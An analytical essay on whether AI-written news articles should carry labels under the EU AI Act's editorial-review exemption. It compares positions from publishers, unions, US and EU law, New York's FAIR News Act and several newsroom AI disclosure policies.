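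But these remedies depend on someone having a grievance. If the article on the swimming pool reversed the council's nine-to-six vote, nobody's reputation would suffer, so probably nobody could sue, and the paper would print a correction only if someone noticed. Press councils don't cover every publication. EMMA and ENPA themselves told the Commission that some countries have no press council, that some publications choose not to join one, and that membership might not be public. A bank or consultancy that uses the exemption for its own commentary will usually have no press council.

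A publisher can reply that a label wouldn't correct the vote either. Liability has the same gaps for articles that people write, and nobody proposes a warning on those. This reply is good if editors catch a model's errors about as often as a reporter's, but much weaker if the fluency of machine text makes its errors harder to catch.

At best, the accountability argument supports only the condition on responsibility. The unions' presumption infers editorial control from that responsibility, but Taylor Wessing's explanation supports only the reverse inference, that someone who exercises editorial control thereby assumes editorial, and so legal, responsibility. A publisher can be legally responsible without having exercised control, as the daily with the unread summaries shows.

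The unions also leave open whether an authority could rebut the presumption. If it could not, the press would have to meet only one of the two conditions, and unread articles would be exempt. If it could, the authority would have to prove that no review took place, which is difficult without records, and the unions also object to keeping records. The European Commission chose a middle course. It lets media organisations rely on their existing processes, but only if they follow them in practice.

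### Origin and accuracy

VAUNET worries that readers will mistake a label about where a checked article's words came from for a judgment about whether they are true. It warns that labelling could call into question the "trustworthiness and value of editorial content", and that a requirement that covers assistive uses of AI could damage the credibility of material that editors have checked. It also objects to giving journalism the same label as content made to deceive.

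There is a statistical side to this that the broadcasters don't spell out. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 AI-written texts in a year. Editors check 800 of them, and 1 percent of those still contain a serious error. The other 200 go out unchecked, and 10 percent of those contain one. (The numbers are invented.) The two labelling rules then give readers quite different information:

| Rule | Texts with a label | Serious errors among them | Error rate |
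|---|---|---|---|
| Label only unchecked texts | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Label all AI-written texts | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |

With the exemption, a label is a fairly good reason to double-check a text. If checked texts were labelled too, the label would cover so many sound articles that readers could infer much less from it about any one of them. But this depends entirely on the checks working. If 8 percent of the checked texts also contained an error, the labelled texts would be barely worse than the unlabelled ones, and most of the errors would be in texts without a label.

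The broadcasters' letter on deep fakes makes a related argument. In EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), the lawyer Sophia Wistehube says that if warnings become ubiquitous, "people will stop noticing them". The letter itself, published by the sales houses' association egta as *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* (2026), calls this "banner blindness" and warns that too many labels would create a perception of unreliability and undermine trust in the media.

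These two fears are in tension, because a label that readers no longer notice can't do much to reduce their trust. Both might be true for different readers, or at different times if readers are distrustful at first and indifferent later. A publisher who relies on both should say when each applies.

The obvious objection is that if a short label misleads readers, it should be replaced with a longer one. "Drafted with AI, checked by our editors" is true and gives readers both facts. Some readers may also care about a text's origin for its own sake, and a newspaper is in an uncomfortable position if it argues that people should not learn a true fact because they will react badly to it. Defenders of the exemption can answer that newspapers may still print the longer notice if they think their readers want it. Opponents will say that the papers with the most to hide are the least likely to do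 so. How much these arguments matter depends on how readers respond to labels, which experiments have measured.

### Where to draw the line

Newsrooms now use AI for so many tasks that it is hard to write a rule based on the amount of AI in an article. Suppose the reporter on the pool story records the council meeting and transcribes it with software. AI then suggests a headline, tightens the third paragraph and corrects the grammar. Most people would say the reporter wrote this article, but they would be less sure if AI had also drafted the background section.

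A rule based on the share of machine-written words would miss some articles and wrongly label others. If a model drafts 400 words from meeting minutes and an editor rewrites 210 of them, 190 words, or 47.5 percent, are still the model's. The article would not need a label under a 50 percent threshold, although the model may have chosen every fact in it. An AI translation would need one even if a person did all the reporting, because all of its text is machine-written. A rule that covered any use of AI would require labels on nearly everything.

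The exemption depends on whether somebody examined the substance of a text, so nobody has to count how much of it AI wrote. An editor usually knows whether that review took place, but it may be impossible to work out which phrases came from which program. VAUNET argues more narrowly that assistive use of AI should not trigger any duty if it leaves the meaning unchanged.

The exemption has its own threshold, meaningful editorial control. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), an article for organisations that finance journalism, calls this standard vague. The media law scholar Krisztina Rozgonyi told the forum that regular professional practice is enough, though smaller outlets may now have to put their policies in writing. A newspaper that uses the exemption must therefore decide how much checking is enough instead of how much AI is too much. If it has not reviewed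 a text, it must still decide whether AI "generated or manipulated" it.

The law could also distinguish between minor and substantial uses of AI. Article 50(2) of the same Act already does so for providers, who need not add machine-readable marks where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Lawmakers could have given newspapers a similar test. Some groups would also accept a rule that covers nearly everything. Fifteen creative-industry organisations wanted visible or audible labels from all deployers of generative AI and "firmly reject broad exceptions", as Mangin reported in *Fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*.

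The remaining part of the threshold argument still has some value. Any line will be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but that alone is no reason to abandon it. Checking at least affects whether an article is accurate, which makes it a better basis for the line than word count. The argument supports the review condition but has no bearing on who is responsible. It also depends less than the other arguments on how readers react to labels.

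### A reward for checking

If every AI-written article needs a label, a publisher that checks its articles gets the same label as one that doesn't. The exemption lets the careful publisher leave the label off. In their statements, the trade bodies emphasize responsibility and trust and say little about this point, though it may be the best one for lawmakers.

The exemption gives publishers an added reason to check AI-written articles. Let *c* be the cost of checking an article, *E* the publisher's expected loss from errors a check would prevent, and *L* the loss of readers or reputation it expects from a label. If all AI text needs a label, the publisher bears *L* whether or not it checks, so it checks only when *c* < *E*. With the exemption, checking also avoids the label, so the publisher checks when *c* < *E* + *L*.

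Suppose it costs a newspaper €20 to have an editor spend half an hour checking an AI-written article, the errors avoided are worth €5 to the newspaper, and a label would cost it €30. If every AI text needs a label, the newspaper publishes the article unchecked, because the check costs €20 and saves only €5. If edited text is exempt, the check also avoids the €30 cost of a label, so it saves €35 and the newspaper does it.

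In the model, the incentive works only if *L* is fairly large, so it comes from the same reader reaction that VAUNET considers unfair. If readers don't care about labels, a publisher can print one and skip reading the text, much as AP did with most of its template-written earnings stories. The arguments about readers' distrust and about incentives therefore depend at least partly on the same assumption.

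The publisher's third option is to skip both the check and the label and hope that nobody finds out. Let *q* be the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost. The publisher then checks only if *c* is also less than *E* + *q*. If the chance is one in 10,000 and the cost is €50,000, *q* is €5, and checking costs twice as much as the €10 it saves. A low chance of detection therefore removes the incentive to check, however much readers dislike labels.

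In a 2026 handout, the German advertising federation ZAW advises that advertising texts should fall outside the disclosure rule, and that any within it need no label once they have been reviewed, which it says is probably always the case for published advertising. If an industry can say in advance that all its texts qualify, the exemption isn't changing what anyone does. Even when an advertisement makes health claims, and so does fall within the rule, the client may approve it after looking at the slogan and logo without checking the facts.

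One argument for the exemption is that some businesses will now pay for better evidence of their checks. Labrador CMS, a publishing system for newsrooms, advertises a log of when journalists edit AI-drafted text as an "audit trail that backs up your editorial exemption". This is a vendor's pitch, and a log of edits can't show that a journalist checked the text against its sources. But it suggests that the exemption can create demand for records that the law does not require.

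### Editorial freedom and compelled speech

The last argument is that the state should not dictate what a newspaper prints about its own work. This would apply even if labels were harmless and everyone obeyed the rule.

The two unions make a version of this argument, although they were objecting to the paperwork attached to the exemption. The first draft of the Code would have required anyone relying on the exemption to document who the editor-in-chief was, the review measures, the date of approval and which version was final. The unions called this a direct interference with editorial freedom, which has constitutional protection in both countries, and warned that it "opens the door to indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They concluded that any labelling rule needs an effective exemption that leaves room for editorial autonomy.

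American law has the strictest limits on forcing newspapers to print something. In 1972 the Miami Herald published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida House of Representatives, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law gave candidates the right to have a reply printed free of charge, as prominently as the attack. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. Printing replies takes money and space, but the Court held that the law would fail even if it took neither, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. On this view, a compulsory AI label is a smaller intrusion of the same kind, because the government makes the paper print words that its editors would have left out.

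Governments nonetheless often compel businesses to disclose facts, and the Supreme Court allows much of this. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Court upheld the requirement to mention those costs. A state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. This test is far easier for a government to pass than the one for ordinary speech.

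A supporter of labels would argue that "AI wrote this" is such a fact. The publisher would answer that a news article is not an advertisement, even though the newspaper sells it, so the looser test doesn't apply. McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) helps the publisher, because the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and treated the author's name as part of the content that a writer may include or omit. Supporters of labels can cite a 1913 decision in which the Court upheld a federal law that made newspapers mark paid articles as advertisements. But that law was a condition of cheap postage, and the ruling is older than most of modern free-speech doctrine. American courts would probably be sceptical of a general duty to label news, and a bill in New York may eventually bring the question before them.

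EU law gives publishers less protection. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. But Article 52 allows limits that are set by law, respect the essence of these rights, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest. A right of reply like the one struck down in Florida is ordinary law in much of Europe, and EU legislation requires member states to ensure one, or an equivalent remedy, for television. A European court would therefore be unlikely to reject a label simply because it is compulsory.

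A court would ask whether the label goes further than necessary. A rule that exempts text with another safeguard is easier to defend as proportionate than one that covers every text. A publisher could even argue that the Act would be unlawful without the exemption, though that is hard to argue when the label is only two letters long.

German politicians have also raised the question of who should enforce the rule. The country's constitution keeps media supervision at arm's length from government, and in 2025 the federal states objected to a draft law that would have given the job to the Federal Network Agency, which takes instructions from the federal government. In a submission from Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz (2025), the office of that state's premier, they asked that the independent state media authorities supervise the clause on public-interest text, and they quoted VAUNET in support.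 The states accepted that the clause protects trust in the media and did not oppose labels, but they wanted to keep ministers out of its enforcement.

Enforcing the exemption would intrude more on editing than enforcing a label on all AI text, which complicates the editorial freedom argument for it. To enforce the label, an authority would have to find out whether a newspaper used AI. To enforce the exemption, it would also have to find out who read the article, when, and how carefully. The unions recognised this, so they wanted legal responsibility to be accepted in place of proof of review. The final Code does not require newspapers to keep records of individual reviews, which protects editors from inspection but makes it harder for anyone else to know that they reviewed the text.

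## The case for labelling AI-written text even after editing

Requiring a label even after editing would be easier to enforce than the exemption. But the main argument for the requirement is about what labels are for, and would hold even if regulators could watch every editor at work.

### What an editor's check leaves unchanged

According to the Code's recitals, a label informs people that content has an artificial origin or that AI altered it, and isn't meant to tell them whether the content is trustworthy. Suppose a language model drafts the article on the swimming pool, and the editor checks every figure against the minutes and finds no errors. Readers now have better reason to believe the article, but the model still wrote every sentence. If the label is about where a text came from, it is hard to see why the check should make it unnecessary.

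Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI-generated journalism*, nearly two years before the rule took effect, that the editorial exemption fits poorly with the most plausible purpose of the clause on text. A bare label does little to help people judge reliability, because "AI-generated" doesn't indicate whether an article is any good. It also doesn't help them exercise their rights, since publishing synthetic text is legal and a reader can complain to an authority only about a breach of the Act itself. That leaves what the paper calls a dignitarian purpose, a moral right to know when one is reading a machine's text. The researchers ask why such a right should apply only to matters of public interest, or lapse when an editor steps in.

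The European Commission's answer is on its page about the Code, which describes the obligations in Article 50 as addressing "risks of deception and manipulation". On this view, the label states a text's origin only as a precaution against misleading people. The recital that separates origin from trustworthiness also supports this reading, because it locates the risk in text published without human review and editorial control. Once somebody has checked the pool article and a publisher answers for it, readers believe nothing false, because the pool really is closing and the vote really was nine to six.

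That reply addresses the article's content well, but not always its authorship. When Gannett's papers near Boston ran Espresso's drafts under a reporter's byline, readers who assumed from the byline that the reporter had written the words were mistaken, even if the story was accurate. The Commission's reasoning is much stronger for articles without a byline, because readers aren't told who wrote them. It would justify exempting reviewed text unless it is published under the name of someone who didn't write it, but the exemption has no such condition.

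The Act's other rules also make the deception reading look incomplete. An editor's review doesn't remove the provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark or the duty to label a deep fake. Piasecki and colleagues offer a reason for treating video more strictly than text: a deep fake by definition resembles something real and falsely appears authentic, and checking can't change that. The clause on text covers anything meant to inform the public, whether or not what it describes is real. This is a fair defence of leniency towards text, but it also means that the clause covers plenty of text that misleads nobody, such as an accurate storm warning that no one read before it went out. Labelling that warning makes sense as a precaution, since nobody could know it was accurate without checking it.

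The exemption makes sense if the label is a precaution, but not if readers have a right to know whether AI wrote what they read. The Code's wording supports both interpretations, and the Act doesn't specify which is correct.

Piasecki and colleagues tried to close the gap by interpretation. They proposed that text should escape the label only if a journalist had "sufficiently transformed" it, beyond paraphrase, so that it no longer counted as AI-generated. But text that isn't AI-generated needs no label anyway, so the exemption would do nothing on their reading, and courts generally avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. The Commission's Guidelines instead base the exemption on whether a person examined the substance, not on how much of it the person changed. Keeping the label on edited text would probably require changing the law.

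### The reader's choice

The right to know doesn't depend on AI writing worse than people. Piasecki and colleagues point out that readers trust some journalists more than others, that some readers might even prefer AI, and that concealing a journalist's authorship would mislead people as much as concealing AI's. Similarly, EU law makes producers stamp eggs with a number for the farming method, from 0 for organic to 3 for cages, and nobody proposes dropping the number once an inspector has found the eggs safe to eat.

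Readers have various reasons to care whether AI wrote a text, even one that an editor has revised. A subscriber may not want to pay for text that cost the paper almost nothing to produce, or may object to how AI companies obtained their training material. Authorship matters more in an editorial, because readers want to know what somebody thinks. An editor who checks the facts in an AI-written editorial has not necessarily formed the opinion in it, though an editor who approves it has at least adopted that opinion.

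Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made what they read, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026). The Act does not give them that right when they read a properly edited newspaper article.

Piasecki and colleagues also surveyed 227 Dutch adults, and 60.3 percent agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news and nobody had told them. The question didn't mention an editor, so the result doesn't show how people feel about text an editor has reviewed, although the researchers apply it to such text. Respondents also had only moderate interest in using the information to filter out news from a given source. Their average was 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint of 4, but the researchers count it as above the midpoint.

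A harder problem is that newspapers withhold many facts readers might like to have. They rarely disclose that a reporter worked from a press release and never visited the scene, so a labelling rule needs a reason to treat AI differently. Piasecki and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes differ from a journalist's in cause and frequency, but that is a concern about reliability, which an editor's check does address. A better reason is that readers still assume a person wrote the article. If so, the case for a right to know is strongest now and will weaken as readers come to expect AI in everything they read.

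### When readers find out

Some supporters argue that labels are in publishers' own interest, because readers who discover hidden AI use will feel cheated. Piasecki and colleagues concede that a label may lose a newspaper some readers but think that silence could hurt it more. The Reuters Institute's *Key AI concepts to grasp in a new hybrid journalism era* argues that it is odd to expect people who distrust AI by default to stay loyal once a newspaper tells them it uses AI. It also warns that careful journalism with a label could look less credible than careless AI text without one.

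Whether a newspaper loses more trust by labelling AI-written text or by leaving it unlabelled depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper loses 1 unit of trust if it uses a label and 20 if it is exposed for not using one, and that the chance of exposure is 2 percent. The expected loss from leaving the label off is then 0.4 units, so a publisher who thinks only of its own paper leaves it off. But readers who learn that one paper hid its use of AI may start to suspect the others. If 99 other papers also lose 1 unit each, the expected loss to the whole press is 0.02 × 119, or about 2.4 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost by labelling. Nobody has measured this spillover. Without some spillover, the risk of exposure is a good reason for publishers to label voluntarily but a weak reason to require labels by law.

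Readers may also become more likely to discover that an unlabelled article was written by AI. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that providers that sign the Code commit to offering a tool for checking whether content came from AI. A reader could run an unlabelled article through such a tool, although it won't always detect AI text because editing can weaken a watermark. If it does, a newspaper that relied on the exemption may look as if it had something to hide, even though it acted lawfully.

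### How much news the exemption covers

Piasecki and colleagues asked in 2024 whether everything a media organisation publishes is under editorial control to some extent. If it is, the exemption covers the whole profession, and the labelling requirement applies mainly to people outside it.

The Commission has since ruled out cursory approval, which partly answers this worry, but it also lets media organisations rely on their existing procedures. Taylor Wessing notes that when a news organisation declares to a large platform, under the European Media Freedom Act, that it doesn't provide unreviewed AI content, it is in effect also claiming the AI Act's exemption. The organisation thus claims the exemption for articles it hasn't yet written. Its declaration doesn't prove that any of them has been reviewed, and each still needs its own review.

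Readers therefore learn very little about an article's origin from the absence of a label. An unlabelled article in a national daily may have been written by a reporter, written by a model and checked by an editor, or written by a model and checked by nobody, in which case the paper has broken the law. Few editors will want to print a label that amounts to admitting that nobody checked the text, so readers of established papers will probably rarely see one.

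Defenders of the exemption want readers to infer from a missing label that somebody takes responsibility for the text, while opponents want them to infer that a person wrote it. A single label can't support both inferences. How often the first would be correct depends on how carefully editors check the text and how strictly authorities enforce the rule. The second would often be wrong even if every newspaper obeyed the law, because the exemption allows edited AI text to go unlabelled.

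### Credit and jobs

The European Federation of Journalists wants employers and staff to prohibit AI from generating content without human review, and it insists that AI-generated content be labelled. Its steering committee adopted this position on 30 September 2025, according to the federation's *EFJ publishes its position on Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*. EU law is less strict on both points. It lets a newspaper publish an AI article that nobody has read if the article is labelled, which the federation would forbid. It also lets a newspaper leave the label off an article that an editor has checked, and the federation's summary does not include that exception.

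The federation also wants journalists to receive credit and proportionate pay when companies train AI on their work. Its members have similar concerns. In the European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026), 60 percent of the journalists' unions surveyed were "very concerned" about intellectual property, and the unions were also highly concerned about attribution and job losses. But journalists' organisations disagree about labels. The Swedish and Norwegian unions, for example, want an effective exemption.

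The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* reports that unions at three newspapers owned by the American company McClatchy, the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star, filed grievances over an AI tool that summarises reporters' stories, rewrites them for particular audiences and turns them into video scripts. Under the EU's rule, a newspaper could publish such a rewrite without a label if an editor had checked it. If it ran under the reporter's name, she would have to answer to her readers and sources for sentences she didn't write.

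When a journalist reports and writes an article in Spanish and AI translates it into English, a label would distinguish her reporting from the software's wording. But a crude label, such as the word "generated" above the English version, could hide her work by suggesting that nobody did any reporting. She needs a byline for the reporting and a note about the translation.

The argument about jobs is weaker. A label protects reporters only if readers avoid labelled articles and so make AI copy less profitable. Publishers call that reaction unfair. A universal label might also lead papers to cut editors, because a paper that must label the text either way has less reason to pay someone to check it. The federation avoids this problem by also demanding compulsory review.

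### New York's FAIR News Act

A New York bill originally had the same combination. Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the FAIR News Act in July 2025, and Nily Rozic sponsored it in the Assembly. The first version, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required a notice at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. A separate clause required a human worker with authority to approve, deny or modify AI-generated content to review it before publication "with the disclosure". Review was a condition of publishing and didn't remove the need for a label.

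The sponsors still described the bill this way in their February 2026 announcement, which the New York State Senate published, and many descriptions that followed them are now out of date. The amended text that BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, dates to 28 May 2026 already seems to lack the review clause. The 1 June version, which the legislature passed later that week, has no such clause, but it keeps the label and adds penalties. The Senate passed it 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). BillTrack50 lists 18 Senate sponsors, all but one of them Democrats.

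As passed, the FAIR News Act would let a newspaper publish AI text that nobody has read, as long as it discloses that AI substantially created the text. The final version from the New York State Senate waives this label "if the content is eligible for copyright registration". American copyright protects only what a person created, and it doesn't protect facts. An editor who verifies every figure in an AI draft but changes nothing has added no authorship, so the label is still required, while one who rewrites the draft thoroughly may make it eligible for copyright, and so avoid the label, without checking any of the facts.

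The two laws therefore treat the same newsroom habits quite differently:

| What the editor does with an AI draft | Label in the EU? | Label under the New York bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Checks every fact and changes nothing | No | Yes |
| Rewrites most of the wording and checks no facts | Probably | Probably not |
| Adds one original paragraph and checks no facts | Yes | Unclear |
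| Checks every fact and rewrites most of the wording | No | Probably not |

New York's exception resembles the transformation test that Piasecki and colleagues proposed and has a similar weakness. The US Copyright Office will register the human part of a work that also contains AI text, but the bill doesn't specify whether one original paragraph would make a whole article "eligible". If one paragraph were enough, a publisher could avoid most labels with little effort and no checking.

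Unions were the main backers of New York's FAIR News Act. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) lists the NewsGuild, the Writers Guild of America East, the Directors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as supporters. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, argues that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them. When the bill passed, the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) presented it as a way to restore public trust in journalism. The consumer group NYPIRG also urged the governor to sign it.

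Broadcasters' and news publishers' associations in the state opposed it, along with the free-speech group FIRE and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. Apart from the problem of compelled speech, Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee objects to how it would be enforced. The state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without proving harm, and Rottman fears that a hostile official could use this power against critical newspapers. This is a more serious worry than the fines, which are $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. Still, if every article counts as an offence, 20 unlabelled articles could cost a small paper $96,000.

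Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. It was among the 388 bills awaiting a decision on 4 November, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). No decision had been reported by 5 December. If she signs on the last day, the bill takes effect on 1 March 2027.

Gov. Hochul recently vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate, which is a bad sign for supporters of the FAIR News Act. She called the vetoed bill "inflexible" and objected that it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming, so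 she could raise the same objection. She could also approve it in exchange for lawmakers' promise to amend it next year, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). Such a deal could bring back a review requirement or an exemption for reviewed text.

### China and South Korea

China and South Korea recently introduced labelling rules without an exemption like the EU's. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put visible labels on the text they generate and hidden ones in the file data, and people who post AI-generated content online must declare it. A user can obtain text without the visible label only by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. The rules do not exempt text that an editor has checked. The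 Chinese example has limited value for the argument in Europe, since the Chinese state decides who may publish news.

South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, requires labelling by businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A newspaper that only uses a language model to draft its articles appears to count as a user of AI, so it doesn't have to label them, whether or not an editor has read them. An exemption for editors would therefore be mostly redundant. A newspaper that offered its readers a chatbot would probably have to disclose that the chatbot uses AI.

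### Too many labels, and labels for trifles

Publishers predict that readers will stop noticing the label if it appears on half the paper. Supporters of labelling can reply that a statement of origin can be useful even if most readers skip it, as they do the byline on nearly every article, because it is there for those who want it. This argument suits a line of small type better than the EU's own label, whose capital letters at the top of the text look much more like a warning. Those who want AI origin stated everywhere should probably favour a less prominent label.

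Label fatigue also matters less if the label shows whether anyone checked the text. A single label for all of a newspaper's AI-written articles hides which ones its editors checked and which ones nobody read. Two labels, "AI-written, checked" and "AI-written, unchecked", would make that clear and also tell readers that AI wrote the text. A newspaper could falsely claim to have checked an article, but it could do the same under the exemption by leaving the label off.

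It is harder to answer the complaint that labelling rules would cover trivial uses of AI, such as transcribing an interview. Piasecki and colleagues would require a label when AI writes part of an article's substance, or when a journalist paraphrases AI text, but not when AI only helps with research. New York uses the word "substantially". Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that nobody can tell from that word whether polishing grammar is acceptable, and that a regulator probably couldn't work out how much AI went into each article. Schell (2025), a Reuters Institute paper that offers publishers a framework for deciding what to label, found that regulation had not produced the clear guidelines many had hoped for.

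Even with the exemption, the EU has to define "generated or manipulated", but a newspaper unsure whether AI did enough to count can avoid the question by having an editor check the article. Without the exemption, it would have to answer that question for every article in which AI affected the wording, and a cautious paper would either label far too much or forbid its staff to use the software. A rule covering only text drafted entirely by AI would avoid most of these cases, but it would miss an article in which AI wrote everything except the first paragraph.

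## Disclosure by degree in newsroom policies and proposals

Since 2023, newsrooms have been deciding how much AI use to disclose, and most have chosen to disclose some uses but not all. Their first rules mainly covered how staff used AI. Axios' *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI* (2023) collected several that August. AP told its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", and Insider (now Business Insider) reminded its staff that "ChatGPT is not a journalist". The Guardian called for evidence of a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's permission.

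Rules like these specify who must approve AI text, but not what readers must be told about it. Later policies often don't specify this either. CNTI (2026), a working group on AI and journalism, reviewed the research on newsroom policies and found that the policies tend to stress principles and values and seldom offer practical guidance. An outlet can promise transparency without deciding which articles need a notice. The useful comparison is therefore between triggers, the facts about an article that oblige an outlet to tell readers about its use of AI.

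### What makes an outlet tell its readers

Reuters has one of the plainest rules for when to disclose AI use. In a May 2023 memo to staff, editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni promised "robust disclosures" about AI, but not disclosure of "every step in the editorial process" (The Baron, 2023). Jane Barrett, the agency's head of AI strategy, later summarized the policy in a Reuters report: "If anything is primarily or solely done by AI, we'll tell you". In a staff Q&A published by Talking Biz News, Reuters said it planned to add a disclaimer about AI's role to "all relevant content". Journalists would also log their AI use in an internal channel, which an editor would eventually monitor.

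Galloni's memo left open the possibility that Reuters would publish stories without any human involvement, if its journalists decide the technology is good enough. Those stories would need a label in the EU, however good the technology, because nobody would have examined them. Barrett's test would also cover them.

According to AP, its staff could experiment with ChatGPT in 2023 but not use it for publishable content. A later update allowed a model to translate English stories into Spanish. AP undertook to "clearly indicate the technology's use" on the translations, even though a member of its Spanish-language staff would edit them, reasoning that a translation can change a story considerably. Staff would also edit AI-produced summaries and headlines, but the descriptions of those uses mention no notice.

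This is stricter than the AI Act, which requires no label for a translation that a person has reviewed. AP has kept revising its rules. In July, MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) listed the permitted uses, which include research, translation, headlines and story summaries but not drafting articles. A journalist must review all the output. In October, White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) listed an announcement of updated standards.

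The BBC's *Guidance* (2025), last updated that June, requires any use of AI to comply with the broadcaster's editorial values, and any use in creating, presenting or distributing content to also be "transparent and clear to the audience". It distinguishes direct disclosure, which people see along with the content, from indirect disclosure, which can be in the credits or a website's terms and conditions. Direct disclosure is required if AI "risks materially misleading audiences". IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, gave live text commentaries and face-swapping to hide a contributor's identity as examples.

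The two tiers let the BBC promise transparency about everything without putting many notices on its pages. But a line in the terms and conditions is hardly "clear to the audience", and the European Commission rejects notices that appear only there.

It is also unclear what "materially misleading" means for text. The BBC's stated aim is to label artificial output that people could mistake for real output. The meaning of this is clear for a photograph. For an article, it could mean that the content is false, so an accurate AI article would need no label, or that people would take the text for a journalist's own writing, so nearly every AI article would need one. In BBC (2025), the BBC's designers describe their work on labels and use a third wording, content "created or substantially edited with AI", which would include a faithful AI rewrite that misleads nobody.

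Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, have gone furthest in letting AI write. Reporters send their notes to a rewrite desk, where an editor has a version of ChatGPT turn them into articles. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the reporter gets the sole byline unless they did very little, such as forwarding a press release, in which case they share it with "Advance Local Express Desk".

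In the Washington Post, Oremus and Nover (2026) describe a more open practice, in which each AI-drafted article ends with a note stating that it "was produced with assistance from AI tools" and that staff reviewed it. The two accounts agree if the note appears only on the Express Desk articles, or if the newsroom changed its practice after a backlash in February. Few readers would guess from the words "Express Desk" that software wrote the article, so the disclosure depends mostly on the note. The newsroom is less careful with video, and Poynter found no AI disclosure on two of the newsroom's AI-made clips, one of which featured a talking building.

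The editor, Chris Quinn, defends the reporter-only byline by saying, "I look at AI as a tool, like Microsoft Excel is a tool". The paper never disclosed its use of Excel, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Barrett at Reuters makes the same comparison but uses it to ask at what point AI's involvement becomes relevant to readers. Excel adds up a reporter's numbers but doesn't choose a story's opening sentence or decide which councillor to quote, so the comparison works well for transcription and much less well for drafting.

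Business Insider has taken Quinn's view further. *Business Insider and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reported on a memo that let its journalists use AI "just like any other tool" for tasks such as research. *Business Insider reportedly says journalists can use AI to write drafts* (Hart) reported that the policy covers first drafts and suggests that the outlet won't notify readers. *Business Insider launching AI pilot for "quick news stories"* (Roush, 2025) reported that the editor-in-chief announced a month-long pilot that December. A customised ChatGPT would write quick news stories from a piece of news and selected archive articles, and a Business Insider editor would edit each one. If that editing included a fact-check, a European publisher could publish such stories without a label.

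A newsroom can also avoid the question of disclosure by banning the use of AI in writing. According to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026), the New York Times forbids freelancers to use AI tools to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, though its staff have separate guidelines and approved tools. This works only if everyone obeys the ban, because an editor who doesn't know that a freelancer used AI can't tell readers.

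Jack Lefley, editor-in-chief of PA Media, the British agency formerly called the Press Association, said it "would never use [AI] to generate content" (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*). Yet in 2018 the agency described RADAR's template stories as the joint work of journalists and AI. Both statements can be true only if filling in a template no longer counts as AI generating content. That is a reasonable position, and probably the AI Act's too, but the two statements could easily confuse readers.

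In Japan, the Asahi Shimbun, a national daily, adopted guidelines dated 1 November 2026 that sort AI use into support, organisation and generation. It will explain to readers when generation plays a large part, and it won't publish images or videos that its reporters make with AI, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). (The metadata of that article gives its author as "AIbot".)

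| Outlet | Date | What triggers a notice | May AI write the first draft? | Where readers learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | July 2026; the notice rule is older | AI translation, even after staff edit it | Not among the listed uses | With the translation |
| Reuters | 2023 memo; later test | "Primarily or solely done by AI" | For some material, such as summaries and timelines | Disclaimer in "relevant content" |
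| BBC | June 2025 | Risk of "materially misleading" people | Not stated | With the content; otherwise credits or terms |
| Business Insider | September 2025 | None reported | Yes | Apparently nowhere |
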